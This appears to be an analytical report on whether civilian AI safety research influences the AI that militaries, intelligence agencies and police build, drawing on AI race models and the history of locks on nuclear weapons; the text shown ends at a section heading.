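# Whether civilian safety research can shape the AI that militaries, intelligence agencies and police develop

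## The question and the argument behind it

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police forces buy and build artificial intelligence (AI), but much of the research on making AI safe is done in universities, companies and public institutes. Many people believe that this civilian research has little effect on what the security services do. They expect states to build the AI that they think their security needs, whatever researchers find or companies promise. They also expect state projects to strongly influence how AI turns out, and so they conclude that civilian safety work will not change the outcome much.

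Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) firmly state part of this view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Governments, they write, see AI as a means to military dominance, and voluntary industry pauses "cannot change this reality". They reject a proposal that AI companies halt development once a test reveals a hazardous capability, such as hacking or acting autonomously, and that the major powers halt as well. Their objection is that "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". A test result that alarms a civilian researcher may therefore make the system more attractive to a general. They argue that a treaty would not help unless it could be verified, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

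President Trump has expressed this idea more briefly. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

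Hendrycks and his co-authors argue against relying on voluntary pauses, which is a narrower claim than people sometimes attribute to them. They do not call safety research useless, and they consider research on making current AI systems follow instructions a tractable part of keeping AI under control. An argument that civilian safety work matters little would need several steps beyond the claim that voluntary pauses will not hold states back.

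### Who builds, who buys and who does the research

Militaries, intelligence agencies and police, together called *state security bodies* in this report, use AI for very different things. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) plans to give about 3 million civilian and military staff access to frontier models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Intelligence agencies collect more material than their analysts can read. A commentator quoted in *What Palantir CEO's manifesto tells us* (2026) describes software meant to help them sort and share it, after the FBI and CIA failed to put together what each knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In law enforcement,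 *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the data company Palantir a $30 million contract in 2025 for ImmigrationOS, an AI platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations.

Civilian safety research is work done outside the security services to make AI reliable, keep it under human control and find its dangers. The people who do it include university researchers, the testing teams of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and staff at public bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Much of their work concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims someone intends it to. It is always necessary to specify whose aims these are, because a model that faithfully carries out a commander's intent is aligned with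 the commander even if its developer is appalled by what it does.

"Civilian" here describes where the research happens rather than who uses the model, because the same companies often sell to the Pentagon.

### Findings, commitments and laws

Civilian safety work can reach a state security body as a research finding, as a company's promise or through a law, and these differ in whom they bind. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back a planned model, Astra 6.1, because internal testing had shown that it fell short of safety standards. Anyone who learns of a finding like this test result can use it, including a weapons laboratory, but it binds nobody. OpenAI could have decided not to hold the model back.

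A voluntary commitment is a safety promise or usage limit that a developer adopts without being legally required to. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Usage policies, a developer's rules on what customers may do with its model, are the commitments that affect state security bodies most directly. Because these commitments are voluntary, a developer can drop them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all once banned military use of their models and have since removed the ban, as researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center note.

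A law binds those the legislature names, and carries penalties, for as long as it is in force. Voluntary commitments can become law. On 29 September 2026 technology executives signed the White House Accord, a set of AI safeguards that Trump called "morally binding". No court can enforce it, but its text allows for the measures to be made law later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. State bodies also write rules for themselves. The Pentagon's main example is Responsible AI, a programme of principles and procedures that it began in 2020 and redefined in January 2026.

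### What it means to shape a system

Civilian safety research shapes a state's AI if that AI would have been different without the research, all else being equal. The difference can be at any of four levels. The examples are invented.

- *Whether the state builds the system.* A defence ministry wants an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. University researchers show that at flying height its sensors cannot tell a rifle from a hoe. The ministry drops the project for good.
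- *When it does so.* An air force plans to field a mission-planning model in the spring. An outside laboratory discovers that a phrase planted in the training data can reverse the model's advice, and the air force spends eighteen months retraining it first.
- *How it designs the system.* An intelligence agency takes from a published paper a method by which its translation software flags doubtful passages and sends them to a linguist.
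- *How it uses the system.* A police force buys a tool that drafts reports. After a university study of invented details in such drafts, the chief forbids officers to use it for witness statements. The software stays exactly as it was.

The translation case is an example of transfer, the use of a civilian safety finding in a state security system. The levels can overlap, since a delay that outlasts the war amounts to not building the weapon. But they are distinct, and people who doubt civilian influence at one level may accept it at another. In *Beyond Belief*, a US Army War College article in favour of AI that makes lethal decisions on its own, Hill and Gerras (2024) write that moral objections have a "dismal record" of limiting the development of terrible weapons, but that people do better at governing how armies use a technology once it has spread.

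When an army adopts a safety practice after civilian researchers publish work on it, the research may not be the cause. Suppose researchers publish ways to keep image recognition working in smoke and rain, and an army then begins to test its targeting software in those conditions. The army needs weapons that work in smoke, so its own engineers would have asked for the tests anyway. If the publication brought the tests forward by a year, that year is the only difference the researchers can claim to have made.

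The other false positive occurs when an institution adopts the vocabulary of civilian safety research without the practice. Suppose a defence ministry borrows the words "trustworthy" and "human oversight" from the civilian literature, appoints an official to promote them and prints them in every programme document, but keeps the same tests, pass marks and fielding dates. Nothing has changed at any of the four levels. This is particularly easy to do with AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that Cold War risk analyses, beginning with nuclear systems, set the levels of risk against which engineers still judge defence systems, whereas governments have yet to agree on any such levels for AI. Until they do, an official can call almost any AI system safe without contradicting a standard.

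Nobody can observe what militaries, intelligence agencies and police would have done without civilian research, so the evidence of its influence has to be indirect. One useful sign is that a military gives up money, time or a capability after a civilian finding, which makes it less likely that it wanted the change all along. Secrecy can make civilian influence look smaller than it is, because a classified programme may adopt a civilian method and never tell anyone.

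### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case against civilian influence looks like this:

1. Competition forces states to put advantage before safety.
2. States can get advanced AI without the consent of civilian developers.
3. They take up only those safety findings that serve the mission.
4. Secrecy and legal exemptions keep civilian scrutiny out.
5. What they build weighs heavily in AI's overall course.

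Therefore, civilian safety work changes that course little.

The claim about competition applies even to leaders who are not reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues start from an international system with no authority above the states, in which each must protect itself. Precautions take time, and a government that cannot see into its rival's laboratories may assume the rival is skipping them. It then cuts back too, even if both governments would prefer that both were careful. Formal models of technology races make this reasoning precise. In the extreme case, the three authors think, officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

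American officials have talked in these terms under both parties. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in developing powerful AI. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered in May, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community" (Demarest 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed an AI strategy that requires the leading projects to show progress every month and give users a first demonstration within six months (Department of War 2026). "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said in remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Among the "operational risks" to clear away, he listed barriers from testing and evaluation. These are the checks, before and after a system is fielded, that it does what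 it is required to do.

This reasoning depends on foreign rivals, and it is less obvious how it applies to police. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, makes restraint on military AI conditional on knowing that China, Russia and Iran would not build it, but thinks technology companies should agree among themselves on what they will and will not do for domestic agencies.

If a developer refuses to supply a government with AI, the government can train its own model, download one that has been released openly, try to compel the developer by law, or go to another supplier. The last option is displacement, in which a state buyer switches to a less careful supplier after a careful one refuses or is excluded. The standard example is Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Google declined to renew its Maven contract in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took on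 the work. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for a further $2.3 billion to expand Palantir's Maven Smart System. Defenders of the argument can now also cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits. Their premise is that the state does not need any particular company's consent, which can be true even if the Pentagon cannot do without the AI industry as a whole.

State buyers clearly want some of what the safety literature offers. A national security memo that the Trump administration issued in June 2026 requires AI that is reliable, that holds up beyond expected conditions and that commanders can steer to their intent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Buyers with those requirements will want research that makes a targeting system miss less often. The argument is that they will not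 want the work of a researcher who concludes that nobody should field the system at all, or who worries about harms outside the mission's goals.

The same memo also brings testing in-house. Under President Biden, companies could volunteer their frontier models for testing through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body. In the same month as the memo, Trump also ordered federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", which developers may then open to confidential government review for up to 30 days before wider release (Internet Governance Project, *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*, 2026). When benchmarks and systems are secret, outsiders cannot criticise the benchmarks or tell whether a system uses their research. Legislators further limit outside scrutiny when they exempt defence and national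 security from AI laws, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

Hendrycks and colleagues think state AI projects matter a great deal. In their view, a state rushing for superiority endangers every other state if it loses control of a powerful AI, and threatens its rivals' survival if it keeps control. They also expect dependence on AI to build up gradually. Once armed forces rely on AI, a government that removed it would leave them outmatched, so early choices become hard to undo.

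Together, the premises imply that a state has a reason to hurry and can do so without asking permission. It takes what helps it from civilian research and shows outsiders little of the result. Some commentators go further. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, concludes that the AI safety movement's ideas "cannot meaningfully reduce those risks". The more modest version is harder to test, because its defenders can explain away a fair amount of apparent counter-evidence. If an army adopts a civilian method for making AI reliable, they can reply that the army would have solved that problem anyway.

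## Whether competition dictates what states build

Competition can spread a technology to states whose leaders do not want it. Suppose nine of the ten countries on a continent dislike a new kind of artillery. The tenth adopts it and starts to win border wars. Some of the nine copy it, and the others lose territory to those that have it. Fifty years later, every surviving state has the artillery, although most of the original governments opposed it.

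Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, named this mechanism *military–economic adaptationism* in 2015. He argued that military and economic rivalry keeps technological development on fairly fixed paths, because states that leave those paths grow weaker until they return or lose their influence. Premise 1, that competition forces states to put advantage before safety, is roughly this theory applied to AI. If the theory is right, a researcher who persuades a general not to build a weapon has achieved little, because the general's country will later reverse the decision or fall behind.

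This rivalry can arise even when no state plans to attack, a problem that scholars of international relations call the *security dilemma*. A state that arms to defend itself makes its neighbours less secure, because they cannot be sure that it will never attack. They arm in turn, and all of them pay for weapons that leave them no safer than before.

Dafoe attached conditions to the theory, and the main one is scale. Over a century, the great powers can converge on railways, radar and jet aircraft, whatever their politics, even if engineers, officers and ministers in a single design office spend five years arguing over choices that could have gone the other way.

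The mechanism also needs rivals close and strong enough to harm a state that falls behind. Tokugawa Japan, largely closed to foreigners, let its firearms stagnate for more than two centuries and suffered no harm for it until American warships arrived in 1853. Within fifty years it had a modern army and navy. The technology must also give a net advantage, or the states that adopt it will fall behind.

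There is some statistical evidence for the theory. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues that countries take up new technology because they fear attack or coercion by others. It covers two hundred years of adoption and finds that countries adopt faster when power is spread over several states than when a few hold most of it. This supports the claim that rivalry speeds up adoption, but it is much weaker evidence on whether rivalry also determines what a technology looks like once a state has it.

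Armies can also be slow to adapt. *Engines of Power*, which Dafoe wrote with Jeffrey Ding, finds that electricity took many decades to spread through armed forces. How much a military gained depended on the electrical talent, industry and infrastructure in the civilian economy. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of electricity. If adaptation takes decades, leaders have many years to make good or bad choices.

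### A race between two teams

Adaptationism describes what is left after a long contest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard quantitative model that helps explain why a careful government might cut corners during one. The players are teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they could equally be two countries' military programmes.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's *s* is the probability that its AI works, and 1 − *s* is the probability that it causes a disaster.

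A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between them. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. The three authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

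Suppose two teams know each other's capability. Team A has 1.0, team B has 0.6, and the enmity is 0.8, so each values the other's success at 0.2. If A plans for a safety of 0.6, its score is 0.4 (capability minus safety), and B can beat that with a safety just under 0.2. B would then have nearly a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of about 0.2. If B lets A win, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.2, for an expected value of 0.12. So B cuts its precautions, and A has to cut some of its own to stay ahead.

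The cutting stops when A's safety falls to 0.5. B has no reason to go further, because it could now win only with a safety below 0.1, which is worth less than 0.1 to it, while A's victory is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A wins, as it would have if nobody had cut safety, but it now has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity (here 0.4 / 0.8), up to a maximum of 1.

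If capability counts for twice as much, A has 2.0 and B has 1.2, a lead of 0.8. Since 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, A can take every precaution and still win, because B would have to run more than an 80 percent risk of disaster to overtake it. The chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero. As μ approaches zero, winning depends almost wholly on who takes more risk, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to take any precautions.

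A single pair of capabilities could be a lucky choice. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, enmity 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, enmity 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
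| Two teams, μ = 1, enmity 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, enmity 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

Less enmity always helps, and extra competitors usually hurt. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead does not know whether taking a risk would be worthwhile. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones can be careful, so a disaster usually requires both teams to be weak. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races. States spend a lot on finding out what their rivals can do, so they probably cannot have the safety that comes from knowing nothing.

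The model leaves out luck, since the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a better score only raises the odds of winning, and a parameter called *decisiveness* sets how much. At a decisiveness of 6, for instance, a lead of a tenth of a point gives a 65 percent chance of victory. As decisiveness falls towards zero, states stop cutting corners, because a small lead barely improves their odds. In the case plotted in the paper, letting both sides see each other's capability makes the race safer below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

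So the pressure to skimp on safety should be weaker early in a line of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and stronger once the remaining steps are clear. How strong it is for military AI today depends on whether a lab with slightly more computing power and talent reliably succeeds first, which nobody has measured.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles, against 40 of their own. This fits the idea that a state will take risks if it thinks it is behind and cannot check. But a state that discovers a tenfold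 lead ought to relax, and the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so something other than the race was also driving the programme.

Enmity in these models depends on how bad it would be to come second. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. James Fearon, a contributor, argues that even such an AI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could still hide, move or disguise enough weapons to retaliate. If he is right, the loser of an AI race between nuclear powers would survive with its deterrent intact, and enmity should be well below 1. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they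 believe about the technology, so a government that wrongly thinks second place means defeat will race as if it did.

### Spending a safety discovery on speed

Suppose a safety researcher finds a way to get the same protection with half the loss of capability, so that complete safety takes half a point off a team's score instead of a whole point. In the two-team example, this has the same effect as doubling the weight of capability. Team A can now choose a safety of 1 and keep the same score as before, which removes the 50 percent chance of disaster even though both teams are as hostile and as keen to win as they were. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar proposal, which is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little.

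A only needs to stay ahead of B, so it uses the whole discovery to make its system safer. A real developer might prefer to go faster. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this possibility. Suppose an air force's planning system has a 10 percent chance of a disastrous failure, and a discovery halves the risk at every level of performance. The air force could keep the system as it is and accept a 5 percent risk, or it could make the system faster and more autonomous until the risk is back at 10 percent. Economists call the second response *risk compensation*, and the usual example is drivers who speed up because they are wearing seatbelts.

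Seatbelts still save lives, because riskier driving offsets only part of the protection. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, argues that competition can cancel the benefit of a safety discovery entirely, because each competitor has to match the others' extra performance. The discovery could even increase total risk, although the group thinks this very unlikely in practice because it requires some restrictive assumptions.

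A safety discovery is certain to lower total risk when developers already operate at the *performance boundary*, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive, because they cannot trade the added safety for performance. Below the boundary, small discoveries may not lower risk at all, and only large ones are sure to. However, a safety discovery may also move the boundary by making better systems possible, and developers will then trade some of the added safety for performance.

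This has an odd consequence for premise 1. The developers who reach the boundary are those who care least about safety. If competition forced states to take every risk that gave them an advantage, they would already be at the boundary, and any safety method that didn't lower performance would reduce the danger. People who think states are reckless therefore have less reason than others to dismiss this kind of research. By contrast, a moderately careful state that holds back a powerful system because it seems too risky might field the system after reading a paper on how to make it safer.

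Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a similar result for pairs of rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, each state can field a technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. When the states are not yet fielding the riskiest version, work that makes that version safer may tempt them to use it. A safety discovery is more likely to reduce the total risk when the states are more hostile, since very hostile states would have fielded the risky version anyway. They also find that a capable, hostile state that has fallen somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, because cutting corners is its best remaining chance of winning.

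*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much of a safety gain is lost when competitors respond by racing faster, though it models AI companies rather than states. In its main scenario, three companies race through the last stage of AI development with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the companies kept their speed, the chance would fall to 63 percent. Instead, they move more of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases in which safety research becomes more productive, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain, so most of it remains even when the companies are racing hard. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan does not present these figures as estimates of real risk.

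Higher-performing systems may also be harder to make safe, which *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) calls a *safety tax*. In its model, the safety that a given budget buys falls as performance rises, at a rate that depends on the technology. If the elasticity is one half, doubling performance cuts the safety from the same spending by about 29 percent. A state that develops AI faster then has to spend more just to maintain the same level of safety, and it needs a steady supply of new safety methods to keep its systems from becoming more dangerous.

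### Missile accuracy and the choices behind it

The race models assume that everyone knows what counts as being ahead. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie questioned this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how nuclear missiles became more accurate. He argued that accuracy improved because particular institutions wanted it and fought for it, whereas most people assume it improved because technology does and because each superpower had to keep up with the other.

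The same basic guidance technology improved in different directions because its customers wanted different things. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built its reputation on precise guidance and kept promoting it. The US Air Force wanted great accuracy so that it could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, Polaris, was meant to threaten cities, and moderate accuracy was enough for that. Officers, officials and engineers argued at length about what the Navy's submarines were for before the Navy adopted a missile that could reliably hit silos. Airlines used this kind of guidance to cross oceans, and once it was accurate enough for that, manufacturers worked on making it cheaper and more reliable.

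An adaptationist can answer that MacKenzie studied too short a period. Over five or ten years, an office in the Navy could decide how accurate its next missile would be. Over forty, both superpowers built large numbers of accurate intercontinental missiles, much as the theory predicts. This convergence does not prove the theory, though. Builders on each side used the other side's progress to justify their own, so the two arsenals could have become alike even if extra accuracy had little military use. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to find a state that declined to improve its missiles and suffered for it, but no nuclear war has provided such a case.

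The adaptationist has a better reply: missiles were a special case for this reason. Armies that use a weapon every week quickly find out whether it works, and a service with a foolish theory about it will lose battles. That seems right, and it suggests that competition shapes some military AI more than the rest. Daily combat tests drones harshly, but systems that would advise leaders in a war between great powers get almost no such test, so the beliefs and habits of the institutions that buy those systems will matter more.

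AI may also leave these institutions more to decide than missiles did, because a military can't work out how to use a general-purpose tool just by looking at its rivals. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a specific weapon, and notes that organisations' decisions about how to adopt a technology generally shape its impact. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology itself.

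### Unreliable weapons and shared accidents

Competition can give states a reason to take up safety research, because a weapon that fails in battle is no advantage. Models that subtract safety from capability do not handle this well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that safety is itself an aspect of performance, because nobody wants an unsafe agent, and adds that some design choices may improve both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. Similarly, an army whose drones cannot tell its own trucks from the enemy's will want to fix them however fast its rivals are moving.

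Adaptationists can accept all of this and still keep most of premise 1. Competition weeds out failures that lose battles for the owner. It does little about failures that harm other people, such as a targeting system that often mistakes farmers for fighters but still helps its army win. It also does little about rare failures. A warning system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of starting a war by mistake has a 99 percent chance of not starting one in ten years, and its operators would probably conclude that it was safe. The objection shows that states will want some safety research for their own reasons, but many civilian researchers worry most about failures that are rare or that harm others.

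Accidents can also hurt both sides, which gives rivals a common interest in preventing them. The race models already include this interest, since in all of them a shared disaster is at least as bad for a state as losing. The states take the risk anyway because each fears that its own caution would let the other win. The common interest is therefore not enough unless rivals can act on it together.

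Competing states can sometimes agree to limit what they build. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself because each side may lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, but when the rewards of coming first are high, this also depends on the size of the gap between them. The possible gains from agreement are large. In Gan's scenario, a common rule on how much computing power the companies put into making AI more capable cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent.

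Adaptationists reply that somebody will cheat. Gan finds that a purely voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Governments would also struggle to check on one another. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry recognisable marks, such as distinct hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to government customers.

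The threat of cheating is a serious problem for any agreement to slow down, but it matters less when one state gives another a method for preventing accidents. If the method stops a rival's early-warning system from mistaking a flock of birds for an attack, both countries are safer, whether or not the rival keeps its other promises. The remaining danger is risk compensation, since the rival might respond by giving the system more responsibility.

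### What competition leaves open

Premise 1 is strongest on whether states build a system at all. If a use of AI gives a large advantage that rivals can see and copy, civilian researchers are unlikely to keep it out of every major arsenal for decades. But a state may well cancel a project if researchers show that the system does not work or costs more than it is worth, which the state would otherwise have learned later and more painfully through competition.

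Competition mostly speeds up schedules, as with the Pentagon's demand for monthly progress in its January 2026 strategy. A delay is hard to defend once a rival has fielded the same system. It is easier to defend when the research is still uncertain or the state knows it is well ahead, so in those conditions civilian findings might delay a system by months or a few years. That may be long enough to fix a specific fault.

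Competition has much less influence on design. It favours systems that fight well, but there is usually more than one way to build one. If two designs perform equally and one is less likely to cause a disaster, adaptationism allows a state to choose the safer one, and researchers can make that choice more likely by reducing its cost. However, the state may not keep all of the added safety, for the reasons Trager and colleagues give.

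Rules about use fall in between. If requiring a person to approve each strike slows down a losing commander's drones, he will be tempted to drop the requirement. A rule that puts forces at little disadvantage in battle, such as a ban on choosing targets with an unreliable tool, is more likely to last through a war.

All of this concerns states that face dangerous rivals. A police force that gives up a face-matching system does not risk being conquered by another force. Politicians, companies or the public may press it to use the system, but adaptationism gives no reason to think that it must do so.

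## What outside scientists changed in nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of whether outsiders can influence what a state builds, because both superpowers developed them in secret and believed their survival depended on them. Even so, people outside the chain of command changed how American nuclear weapons work, and a university biologist helped persuade a president to give up biological weapons. Outsiders also often failed, and in one case they warned about a weapon for about fifteen years before anyone acted.

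### The coded lock

Commanders want a nuclear weapon to work every time the president orders its use and never at any other time. The political scientist Feaver (2017) explained that measures that serve one aim can compromise the other. If junior officers near the front are allowed to fire without orders, an enemy cannot stop them from firing by killing their superiors, but one confused officer could start a nuclear war.

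In the 1950s the American armed services cared most about being ready. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group examined a warhead for the country's first ballistic missiles and concluded that anyone who knew the circuits could set off this warhead, or any other it had looked at, with a few tools and a little time. The group's answer was to rely on guards. Stevens (2001), who was an engineer at Sandia, recounts this in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. Sandia designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

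*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons and making more use of the sensors that keep a warhead from arming until it has been through a real launch. Fred Iklé wrote it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Stevens thinks the paper may have been the first to suggest the lock, and also credits Iklé with part of the programme that screens people who handle nuclear weapons.

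Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had separately invented the hardware, a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. One use was in nuclear demolition charges, which are never launched, so a sensor has no launch to detect. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, heard about the switch in 1960. That December he toured NATO bases with members of the congressional committee on atomic energy. At a German airfield they found an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single young American sentry beside it. Agnew saw that a coded switch would let the United States control the weapons without having to control the airfield.

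The result was the *permissive action link*, a lock inside the weapon that interrupts the circuit used to arm it. To open an early version, two custodians, who each knew half of a number, connected a portable box to the weapon by cable and dialled the number in. If it was right, a switch closed the circuit and the crew could arm the weapon in the usual way. A thief could get round the lock only by taking the weapon apart. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

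The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Three high-level committees studied the matter in 1961 and 1962, and some of their studies advised against any lock on the grounds that guards were sufficient. The services even fought the engineers' name for the device, *prescribed* action link, and insisted on "permissive".

President Kennedy had leverage over the armed services because they wanted nuclear weapons sent to NATO allies. He and his national security adviser stopped sending them until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. The locks were also cheap. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave him five options in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The narrowest covered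 missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied bombers on alert, and would cost $2.9 million. The widest covered all the weapons in or intended for the NATO commands, and would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy ordered the widest on 6 June 1962.

Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty: stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make a stolen weapon useless. He expected the existing hardware to do well against a deranged individual and to deter troops from acting on their own, but it could not guarantee that a stolen weapon would be useless. He argued that the lock need not reduce readiness, because officers could keep the number that opened it at any level of command. If the American custodian at the weapon held the number, he would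 be as ready to act as before.

The outside scientists seem to have had a real influence, because the services had known about the custody problem for years and opposed using locks to solve it. But at most the scientists hastened the solution, since American law required American control of these weapons and Congress would probably have forced some remedy eventually. The services also came to see an advantage in the locks. Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000* that the Pentagon wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where Soviet troops might overrun them, and a locked weapon was less dangerous to lose. The American stockpile in Europe kept growing, reaching about 7,000 weapons by the end of the 1960s. This looks like risk compensation, since making each weapon safer also made it easier to justify putting more of them near the front.

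### How civilian the laboratories were

Iklé and the laboratory engineers were outsiders only in a limited sense. The Air Force paid for much of RAND's work, and the government kept Iklé's study classified. A subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T managed Sandia for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. The University of California ran the other two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. No general could give orders to the people in these places, but they had security clearances and their job was to produce weapons. Stevens recalls that Sandia's staff treated the delivery dates in the president's stockpile plan as absolute.

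Sandia's safety advisers had some independence, because the laboratory kept them apart from the groups that built the weapons, and its engineers stayed for decades while military officers moved on every few years. The nearest equivalent in AI is a testing team at a company with defence contracts, or cleared staff at a public body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A university researcher who publishes a paper and hopes the Pentagon reads it is in a much weaker position.

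### Eight zeros

A military service that dislikes a lock on its weapons can install it and then make the code useless. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns the Minuteman, a US missile kept in underground silos. Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear policy, maintained that before 1977 crews had to set a panel to eight zeros, a code they all knew, before their missiles would accept the command to fire. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military had told Congress an eight-zero code had never enabled a Minuteman.

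No public document settles the dispute. Blair had done the job and his account is specific. The denial is categorical but short. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the locks, was not surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon greatly feared that a malfunction would prevent a launch. But he points out that Blair described a control on the missile, while a permissive action link is part of the warhead.

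Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover the Minuteman either. It dealt with weapons for NATO, and the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on that missile until a feasibility report was ready. If Blair was right, the Air Force made a later control useless, although it was meant to restrain the Air Force's own launch officers. Those officers had already found a way round the earlier control, which required two people to turn keys several metres apart at almost the same moment. According to Bellovin's *When your security is too secure* (2025), one officer could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string. Bellovin adds that the Air Force began to use real codes after Blair took the matter to Congress.

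### Safety refits

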